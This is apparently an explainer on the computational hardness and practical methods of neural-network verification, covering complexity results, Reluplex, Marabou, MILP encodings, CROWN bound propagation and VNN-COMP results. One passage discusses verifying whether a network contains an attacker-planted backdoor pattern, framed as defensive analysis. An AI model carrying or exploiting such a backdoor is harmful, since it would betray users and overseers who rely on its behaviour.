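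The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, gives a more precise result. It holds that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with v variables in time 2^o(v), so the exponent must grow in proportion to v. If this is true, the exponent in verification time must grow at least in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and at least in proportion to ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed. This is the sense in which Froese and colleagues call brute-force enumeration "essentially optimal". An algorithm could still halve the exponent for ACAS Xu, reducing 10⁵¹ to about 3 × 10²⁵, without contradicting this result.

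Having few inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to verify unless it is also shallow. With unlimited depth, verification is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. In the proof, the early layers split that input into its digits, and each digit then serves as a separate input.

Approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is hard in the same sense, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty. The grid method needs a Lipschitz bound, and computing the best one is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it to within a constant factor is hard. Engineers can instead use a loose bound that is quick to compute by multiplying one limit per layer.

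### Random noise in the weights

One might object that these networks are artificial. Their weights fit together exactly, while trained weights look noisy, and a little noise might remove whatever makes the problem hard. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on some carefully constructed problems but fast on average after slight random changes to their numbers.

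*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea mathematically. An adversary chooses a network, and random noise then changes every weight and constant slightly. The theorem states that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network the adversary might choose. The theorem assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, which is slightly stronger than assuming they have no efficient ordinary one. The noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1. The networks have one hidden layer, and each neuron has at most three inputs.

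The proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which either all m clauses can be true at once or at least a tenth of them are false under every assignment. Distinguishing these cases is still NP-hard. Soltanalian uses four ReLUs per clause to build a network whose largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. The gap between these outputs and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise's effect stays smaller, so the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

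The theorem shows that noise does not make verification easy in general, but it does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because an adversary still chooses the starting network. Soltanalian notes that efficient algorithms may exist when the number of inputs is fixed, when few neurons are unstable, or when training leaves a comfortable margin.

### Easier networks and harder questions

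Some restrictions do make the problem easier. A network is input-convex if all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. Its output is then a convex function, shaped like a bowl. Proving that the output never falls below some limit is easy, because linear programming can find its minimum.

Proving an upper limit is harder. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so checking the corners is enough, but a box with d varying inputs has 2^d corners. The two-neuron network is input-convex, and its values at the four corners of the square are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without any case split. Five inputs need only 32 evaluations, but 100 inputs would need about 10³⁰. No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in general, because finding the largest output of one input-convex network in Soltanalian's paper amounts to solving an NP-hard problem about dividing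 a graph in two.

Froese and colleagues prove that the best Lipschitz bound is also easier to compute for input-convex networks. The running time is 2^d times a polynomial if the bound limits the effect of changing each input by at most δ, as the grid method requires, but polynomial if the change is measured by its total across all inputs.

The worst-case difficulty of verification depends on the property being checked as well as the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several properties that a security engineer might want to prove. Monotonicity is no harder to verify in the worst case than an ordinary limit on the output, but searching for a backdoor is harder. A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker has trained the network to react to, so the verifier must determine whether any single pattern works on all the relevant inputs. When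 patterns come from a finite set of values, this problem sits one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, the standard ranking of such problems by difficulty. Unless the hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of robustness checks cannot solve it.

Uncertain weights have a greater effect. If radiation or analogue hardware may change the weights, a proof has to cover a range of values for each one. Verification then involves products of unknowns, and finding a violation becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm shows that this happens even when each weight can vary only very slightly, and even in networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

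### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, feeding its internal state back in each time. For a fixed number of steps T, an engineer can write it as an ordinary network with T copies of the original, so the results above apply. If the original has one hidden layer and d new inputs per step, the ordinary network has T hidden layers and Td inputs, and the exponent in the limit rises from d to T²d. For two inputs per step over ten steps, this gives n²⁰⁰.

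Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any computer program. A verifier that could always tell whether such a network ever produces a given output could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The result depends on exact arithmetic, because the simulation stores the program's memory in the digits of a neuron's value and may need an unlimited number of digits. A real network stores its state in a fixed number of bits. If its inputs also have finitely many values, searching all its states would in principle settle the question, but 100 state values of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ states.

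Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain feed-forward layers. Setting the other weights to zero leaves just those layers, so the NP-hardness results also apply to transformers with ReLUs. Their attention mechanism, which mixes information from different positions in a text, multiplies quantities that depend on the input and usually applies an exponential function. This means the network is not piecewise linear, so listing regions and solving linear programs does not work.

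*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any input. It proves this undecidable for the idealised transformers common in theoretical work, whose inputs can have any length and whose arithmetic has no fixed precision. With fixed-width arithmetic, some cases are decidable, but some of those are NEXPTIME-hard, which provably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. A deployed model with a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so the problem is decidable for it, but with 50,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per input, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full-length inputs.

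### Applying a worst-case bound to one problem

NP-hardness concerns how running time grows over an infinite family of problems. It implies that every complete verifier will be slow on some networks (if P ≠ NP), but not which ones, and a particular aircraft controller might not be one of them.

The competition uses 186 ACAS Xu problems: four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. The networks all have the same shape, so the region bound is about 10⁵¹ for every problem, yet some of the original runs took seconds and others never finished. Solvers now settle many of these problems within the competition's limit of 116 seconds.

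The worst-case bound counts regions that might exist in some network of a given shape, and a trained network usually has far fewer. The property being verified may also restrict the inputs enough to exclude most of those regions. A single calculation can show that thousands of the remaining regions are safe, so a solver need not check them one at a time. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many ReLUs, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. If the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample.

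The difficulty of verifying a network can change even when its function stays the same. Relusplitter, a tool whose output appears in the competition, rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. Its developers gave the rewritten problems three times the original time limit.

The bounds are therefore most useful when they are small. A network with two varying inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons has at most 2,081 regions, so even the crudest complete method will finish quickly, whatever the weights. When the bound is 10⁵¹, the only way to find out whether a proof is feasible is to run a solver on the actual network and property.

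## Solving the problem exactly with SMT and MILP

The two classic exact methods are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). For both, the engineer writes the network, the allowed inputs and the violation as one set of constraints, and a solver searches for a counterexample, which is a set of numbers that satisfies them all. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the ReLUs, the only nonlinear part of the network.

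### Reluplex

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. A general-purpose solver can express a ReLU with input z and output y as "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0", but with n neurons it may have to try 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to postpone these choices for as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. Simplex picks a variable that is outside its limits and moves it back, adjusting others so that the equations still hold. It stops with a solution when every variable is within its limits. It also stops if a variable is outside its limits and no allowed change to the others can bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.

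Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its weighted input z and its output y, and temporarily allows y to differ from max(0, z). Once every variable is within its bounds, it picks a pair that still differs in this way and repairs it by changing one of the two variables. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, so the process continues. If Reluplex has to repair the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.

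In the two-neuron network, call the ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂, so that y = y₁ + y₂. The claim y ≤ 0.9 is false, and a solver can refute it by finding an input with y ≥ 0.95. A simplified run looks like this:

1. Start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, which gives z₁ = −1, z₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 0. The output y is too low.
2. Raise y₁ to 0.95. Now y is high enough, but y₁ no longer matches z₁.
3. Raise z₁ to 0.95 as well. This requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.95, so set x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 1.
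4. Now z₂ is −0.05, which matches y₂ = 0. All constraints hold, so (0.95, 1) is a counterexample.

This run needed no split. For the true claim y ≤ 1.2, repairs can never succeed, so the solver has to split. If the first neuron is off, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 1, which settles two of the four activation patterns. If it is on, the solver splits on the second neuron and finds that y is at most 1 in both cases, so it examines three cases in total instead of four.

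The savings are much larger in bigger networks, because each split tightens the limits on other neurons and may make them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the state of the rest. Reluplex also looks for the splits that caused each contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the first five, it undoes the last three together instead of exploring their alternatives.

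### The original ACAS Xu timings

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, which needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how quickly the tools find a solution, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

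The safety properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| No "clear of conflict" with the other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | 42 | proved | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
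| Consistent advice in another input region | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | timeout | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

In these 2017 runs, the 41 proofs in the first row needed about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns.

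Another of their experiments kept the network and the central input fixed and changed only the size of the input set. Reluplex had to prove that the advice stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. For one of the five points they tested, the times were:

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

Making the range ten times wider multiplied the time by more than 2,000, although not a single weight had changed.

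### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou replaced Reluplex in 2019. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes it as an SMT solver that is still based on simplex and postpones case splits. It also deduces facts about activation functions that simplify the problem, and it supports some functions other than ReLU.

NeuralSAT (Duong and colleagues, 2023) relies on conflict learning, a technique from solvers for pure logic problems such as 3-SAT. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Marabou among tools that treat each ReLU's on/off state as a true-or-false variable and learn rules about these variables as they search.

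Suppose the solver has assumed states for 20 neurons and reaches a contradiction. It finds that two of the assumptions, neuron 3 on and neuron 17 off, are enough to cause the contradiction. It then adds the rule "neuron 3 is off or neuron 17 is on" and applies it throughout the remaining search. By contrast, undoing several splits at once, as Reluplex does, saves work only in the current branch.

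With 40 unstable neurons, this rule excludes a quarter of all 2⁴⁰ patterns. A rule involving 30 neurons would exclude only about one pattern in a billion. Conflict learning therefore helps most when a few neurons are enough to cause each contradiction.

### The MILP encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. An engineer can use it to compute the largest possible output directly, instead of checking whether the output can exceed a given limit.

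Let l and u be proven lower and upper limits on a neuron's weighted input z, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode y = ReLU(z) with one extra variable a:

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  y ≤ ua,  with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints give y = z, so z ≥ 0 because y ≥ 0. If a = 0, the second and fourth give y = 0, so z ≤ 0 because y ≥ z. In each case the remaining constraint has no effect, because z lies between l and u. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable a, since a single linear equation describes it. The program therefore contains one yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron, however many neurons or weights the network has.

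A solver such as Gurobi starts by relaxing the problem: it lets each a take any value from 0 to 1. What remains is a linear program, and its optimum is at least as large as the true maximum. For a given z, the relaxed y can be largest where the two upper limits meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest et al., 2025) proves that the relaxed constraints allow exactly the points between this line and the ReLU. These points form a triangle on a graph of y against z.

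Both neurons in the two-neuron network have l = −1 and u = 1, so each relaxed output is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting the inputs gives

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2  and  y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The sum is at most x₁ + ½, so the relaxation proves y ≤ 1.5. The program reaches this value at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½, for example, where each relaxed neuron outputs ¾ but each real neuron outputs ½. This bound is tighter than the 2 you get by adding the neurons' separate maxima, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 1.2.

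The solver then splits on a₁. When a₁ = 0, the upper limit on y falls to 1. When a₁ = 1, it stays at 1.5, so the solver also splits on a₂, and the maximum is 1 in both resulting cases. The solver has now proved that y never exceeds 1 by solving five linear programs.

### How the limits affect the cost

The encoding includes l and u, and loose values weaken the relaxation. For both neurons, −2 and 2 are also valid limits on z, but with them the relaxation of the two-neuron network proves only y ≤ 2.5. In a deep network, loose limits in one layer also loosen the limits in the next, so more neurons look unstable.

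Much of the speed of Tjeng and colleagues' tool comes from quickly computing good limits on neuron values. The tool first uses interval arithmetic, which adds up the extreme values of a neuron's inputs. It solves slower linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undecided. It also computes the limits over the small set of allowed images rather than all possible images. When they removed this restriction on a classifier of handwritten digits, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds and the mean number of cases in the search from 2 to 650.

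That classifier was trained for robustness on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved robustness for all the others. At least half of the images needed no splitting. Tjeng and colleagues also verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They could do this because most of these neurons were stable for the allowed inputs. Their tool was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier.

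### Unstable neurons and network size

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of yes-or-no variables directly. They took one image and one MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, and computed limits for the neurons in the third layer. They kept the allowed changes to the image fixed and varied how many of the earlier ReLUs the solver treated exactly rather than relaxed.

| ReLUs treated exactly | Seconds | Average gap between lower and upper limits |
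|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

With up to about 20 ReLUs encoded exactly, Gurobi could avoid checking most of the possible cases. Beyond that, solving time rose steeply while the bounds hardly improved.

*E-Globe* reports a similar pattern in full verification problems. Li and colleagues ran a MILP solver on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a network with 512 ReLUs. The solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Even a network with 100 ReLUs averaged 161 seconds per image when the pixels of MNIST digits could change by up to 0.1.

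The effect of size alone is harder to test because a larger network has to be trained separately, so its weights differ too. Two comparisons by Liao and colleagues come close. Each tested a five-layer and an eight-layer network on the same 100 images of digits, with the same allowed change. With 100 neurons per layer, α,β-CROWN, a leading tool that combines branch and bound with bound propagation, left 50% of the images undecided on the five-layer network and 58% on the eight-layer one. With 200 neurons per layer, the shares were 46% and 54%.

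The other comparison concerns a different property. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier's answer stays the same no matter which few pixels change or what values they take. The tool was tested on three similarly trained networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. When five pixels could change, it proved the property in 91%, 89% and 91% of the cases without a known counterexample, so tripling the number of neurons made almost no difference. On the smallest network, going from three pixels to six cut the share of cases proved from 100% to 63% and raised the mean time for a successful proof from 0.3 to 54 seconds.

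These comparisons suggest that extra layers don't necessarily make verification much harder, but a broader property usually does. However, they cover only small image classifiers, and the tools were not pure SMT or MILP solvers.

### Using exact solvers on part of a problem

Liao and colleagues use MILP more sparingly. Their method works through the network layer by layer and solves a separate small MILP to compute limits for each neuron. Only a few earlier ReLUs get yes-or-no variables in each MILP. For the network with five layers of 100 neurons, the method treats about 48 ReLUs exactly when computing limits for the second layer, and fewer for most later layers.

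To choose these ReLUs, the method first solves the relaxed program. It then scores each ReLU by how far its relaxed output is from its true output and how much this error affects the neuron whose limits it is computing. With this score, the method needed about a sixth as many yes-or-no variables as an earlier selection rule to get equally tight limits.

The full procedure runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and uses partial MILP only on images still undecided. The table compares it with other methods on the first 100 images of each dataset. One of these, nnenum, tracks whole sets of values through the layers. The smaller network classifies MNIST digits, and the larger one, which has about two million parameters, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The last row gives the number of images for which no attack succeeded, and no sound method could verify more images than that.

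| Method | Time limit per image | 500 ReLUs: proved, mean time | 16,634 ReLUs: proved, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 10,000 s | 28%, 6,200 s | not run |
| Full MILP | 10,000 s | 40%, 6,100 s | not run |
| nnenum | 2,000 s | 46%, 1,046 s | 22%, 1,020 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40%, 1,026 s | 42%, 373 s |
| α,β-CROWN, then partial MILP | – | 77%, 46 s | 51%, 417 s |
| No known counterexample | – | 90% | 62% |

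Partial MILP gains speed by giving up completeness. In the two-neuron network, treating only one neuron exactly leaves the limit at 1.5, while treating both exactly lowers it to 1. Because the method is incomplete, it left 13% of the images undecided on the smaller network and 11% on the larger one.

Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard to verify. For contrast, they included one that its developers had trained to be easy to verify. It has 107,496 ReLUs, yet α,β-CROWN left no image undecided and took an average of two seconds. However, the network classifies only 29% of the images correctly.

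*E-Globe* combines a nonlinear optimiser, which searches for the worst allowed input, with bound propagation, which provides the proof. The optimiser represents each ReLU exactly but may stop at a local optimum. Above about 120 yes-or-no variables, it was typically 100 times faster than MILP. The comparison is uneven because the MILP solver can also prove that no counterexample exists, which the optimiser can't do alone.

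Deng and colleagues also ran a pure MILP solver on their few-pixel problems. On fully connected networks, it proved 1,245 of 1,817 cases and their tool proved 1,599. On convolutional networks, which had 3,604 to 34,688 neurons, MILP proved none of the 1,372 cases and their tool proved 1,200.

Even so, their tool falls back on MILP when it has narrowed a problem to one set of pixels and still can't solve it. This happened in 7.4% of the successful proofs. On their smallest network, with 384 neurons, these leftover problems had only three varying inputs. When Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN there, the tool became ten times slower on average. An exact solver can thus be faster when few inputs vary, as in many small controllers.

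### Choosing an exact solver and reading a timeout

An engineer should first compute the bounds l and u for every neuron, which usually takes seconds, and count the unstable neurons. If there are a few dozen, MILP is a sensible first choice, especially when the exact worst case matters, such as the largest steering command a controller can give. SMT suits properties with many "and" and "or" conditions. With more than about a hundred unstable neurons, an exact solver may still finish, but a faster incomplete method should run first so that the exact solver handles only the unresolved cases.

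A timeout is not evidence for or against the property. If Katz and colleagues had stopped every run after ten hours, they would have recorded a timeout for both a true property that took 50 hours to prove and a false one whose counterexample took 11 hours to find.

A problem that times out in one verifier may still be solvable with another. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Five of the verifiers run on CPUs. Of 2,500 problems with MNIST ReLU networks, 1,913 were solved by at least one of these five, but only 42 were solved by all five.

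A MILP solver that stops early still gives a proven upper bound on the output and the worst input found so far. The true maximum lies between the output at that input and the upper bound. If the solver stopped after the first linear program in the two-neuron problem, the engineer would know that y is at most 1.5, which might be enough for the application.

A longer time limit often yields few additional proofs. On the 500-ReLU network, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved only from 33% to 40%. Trying another tool, tightening l and u, or dividing the input set into smaller parts, each with fewer unstable neurons, usually helps more.

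## Branch and bound with bound propagation

A MILP solver has to solve a linear program for every case it examines, but the strongest current tools avoid nearly all of that work. They compute a guaranteed bound on the network's output using little more than matrix multiplication, split the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and repeat the calculation on each part. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools seem to be converging on this approach, running on GPUs.

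### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For the two-neuron network, this gives only the loose bound y ≤ 2, because it bounds each ReLU separately even though the two reach their maxima at opposite values of x₂.

Linear bound propagation keeps that information by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead. For each unstable ReLU, it can use the upper edge of the triangle in the MILP relaxation. When the formulas for the two neurons are added, x₂ cancels:

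y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5.

The relaxed MILP gave the same bound, but this calculation needs no solver. It still doesn't prove y ≤ 1.2.

CROWN, the algorithm at the core of α,β-CROWN, extends the idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. To get an upper limit, CROWN replaces each ReLU output that has a positive weight with a line above the ReLU, and each one that has a negative weight with a line below it. This leaves a weighted sum of that layer's z values, which are themselves weighted sums of the ReLU outputs one layer earlier. After repeating the substitution for every layer, CROWN has a single linear formula in the network's inputs, a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + c. If each input xᵢ lies within εᵢ of a central value mᵢ, the formula's largest value is

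Σ aᵢmᵢ + Σ |aᵢ|εᵢ + c.

For x₁ + ½ on the unit square, m₁ and ε₁ are both ½, so the result is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. The lines depend on each neuron's limits l and u, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for the neurons in every earlier layer. *Clip-and-Verify* calls these limits intermediate bounds.

### Splitting until every case is settled

When the bound is not good enough, the tool checks whether the suspected violation is real. The value of 1.5 at (1, ½) is a false alarm, because the network's true output there is only 1. The tool therefore splits the problem, first on one neuron and then, where necessary, on the other:

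| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + ½ | 1.5 |
| First neuron off | (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 | 1 |
| First neuron on | (3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 | 1.5 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

As with Reluplex, three cases are enough to prove y ≤ 1.2. In a larger network, one bound after a few splits can settle all the remaining patterns, possibly billions of them.

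The order in which a tool visits cases matters when the property is false, because the search ends at the first counterexample. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, point out that standard branch and bound visits cases in the order it creates them. Their tool, Oliva, starts with the case that seems most likely to contain a counterexample, judged by how far its bound falls short of the requirement and how many splits led to it. Early in the search, a second version sometimes tries lower-ranked cases, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools for MNIST classifiers and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The order helps much less when the property is true, because a proof has to settle every case.

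### Better slopes, split constraints and cutting planes

The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because αz never exceeds max(0, z) for such a slope. The choice of slope can greatly affect how tight the bound is. For the lower bound on y in the two-neuron network, a slope of 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −1. A slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The best slopes are not obvious in a deep network, so α-CROWN improves them step by step with gradient ascent. The bound is sound even if the method stops early, because every slope in the range is valid.

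Splits create another source of looseness. After a split, plain CROWN treats the neuron as on or off, but it still searches the entire input box, including points where the neuron is in the other state. If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ − 1, and the lowest value of this formula on the square is −1, at x₁ = 0. No point with x₁ = 0 turns both neurons on, however. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) deals with this by adding a multiplier β for each split. Since z₁ and z₂ can't be negative in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the formula:

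y ≥ 2x₁ − 1 − β₁(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the terms on the right cancel, leaving y ≥ 0. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the tool can adjust them along with the slopes instead of calling a linear-programming solver.

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes some points from the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. The learned rule "neuron 3 is off or neuron 17 is on" from the previous section can be written as a₃ ≤ a₁₇, where each a is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The inequality also excludes relaxed values such as a₃ = 0.7 and a₁₇ = 0.2. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already settled. *Clip-and-Verify* compares these methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier for which at most 53% of images could be proved robust. β-CROWN alone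 proved 42%, GCP-CROWN 47.5% and BICCOS 48%. Adding either kind of cut raised the average time per proof from 4 seconds to about 10.

### Clipping

A bound that fails to prove the property on the whole input box often proves it on part of the box. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ x₁ + ½ proves y ≤ 1.2 wherever x₁ is at most 0.7. On the remaining strip, from x₁ = 0.7 to 1, tighter limits on z₁ and z₂ give y ≤ (2x₁ − 0.4)/1.3. This proves the property up to x₁ = 0.98, but the bound rises to about 1.23 at x₁ = 1. Recomputing the bound on the last strip gives 1.02, which completes the proof without splitting on either neuron.

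*Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping and normally applies it after each split. To find the new limit for one input, it sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. The remaining region is then always a box, and the tool can quickly update the neurons' limits from stored formulas. In one example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the update takes 0.3 seconds per case, while repeating the full bound propagation takes 10 seconds.

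Complete clipping uses the constraint directly, as well as the smaller box, to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. With one constraint, the tool finds the exact best value of a single multiplier by sorting at most one candidate value per input. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten iterations.

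The next table shows how many cases α,β-CROWN examined on three benchmarks, and how long its successful proofs took in total.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

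Complete clipping removed 96%, 79% and 52% of the cases, but each case takes longer to process, so the time fell much less, and on NN4Sys it rose by 80%. The number of cases can double with each level of splitting, so even a 96% reduction offsets fewer than five levels.

GPUs make these large counts manageable because they can compute bounds for many cases at once. In one of the paper's hardest tests, the tool tried to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable throughout a large set of states. With complete clipping, it finished after examining 1.1 billion cases in 22 hours, or about 14,000 a second. With relaxed clipping it needed 2.6 billion cases and 58 hours, and with no clipping it hadn't finished after three days. For a larger set of states, only complete clipping succeeded, with about 1.5 billion cases in 29 hours. At 14,000 cases a second, 2³⁰ cases would take 21 hours and 2⁴⁰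 would take two and a half years.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A tool can also split the input box instead of fixing a neuron's state. In the two-neuron network, splitting at x₁ = ½ and x₁ = ¾ produces three boxes, on which the linear bounds are about 0.67, 0.9 and exactly 1.2, which proves y ≤ 1.2. If the tool keeps halving the box next to x₁ = 1, it needs eight boxes to prove y ≤ 1.01. No finite number of boxes proves y ≤ 1, because the second neuron is unstable in any box that contains the corner (1, 1). Splitting on neurons proves y ≤ 1 with three cases. Input splitting therefore works best when the property holds with some margin.

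The advantage of input splitting is that a smaller box tightens the bounds on every neuron at once. After a neuron split, tools have usually kept the intermediate bounds from the start of the run because recomputing them takes too long, though clipping is one way to update them with little computation. Input splitting also works the same way for any activation function, whereas neuron splitting for functions other than ReLU needs a well-chosen point at which to divide the range of z.

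With input splitting, as with a grid, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image once would give more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. A tool needn't cut every input, but halving the range of a single pixel usually tightens the bounds very little. Neuron splitting produces at most 2^U subproblems for U unstable neurons, regardless of the number of inputs.

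Input splitting is thus the natural choice for a controller with up to about ten varying inputs, especially if the network is large and many of its neurons are unstable. Neuron splitting suits image classifiers and other networks with many inputs, provided that most neurons are stable. It also suits safeNLP's sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs but only 128 ReLUs. *Clip-and-Verify* uses input splitting for the three benchmarks in the table above and neuron splitting for image classifiers. Some tools support both methods. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and that CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time.

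### How the competition works

VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the others form an extended track.

Each team picks one of several cloud computers that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the others have fewer processors and a GPU. The eight highest-ranked tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each problem, and the limits should add up to no more than six hours per benchmark. The limit is 100 seconds per problem for CIFAR-100, for example, and about 20 minutes for VGG16. Tools earn no extra points for finishing early.

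On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share. A score of 100 therefore means that no tool did better, not that the tool solved every problem. The leading scores in the regular track were:

| Place | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN, 1,567 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT, 1,430 | Vibecheck, 2,279 |
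| 3 | PyRAT, 1,228 | PyRAT, 1,814 |
| 4 | CORA, 987 | NeuralSAT, 1,726 |
| 5 | NNV, 796 | NNV, 1,150 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

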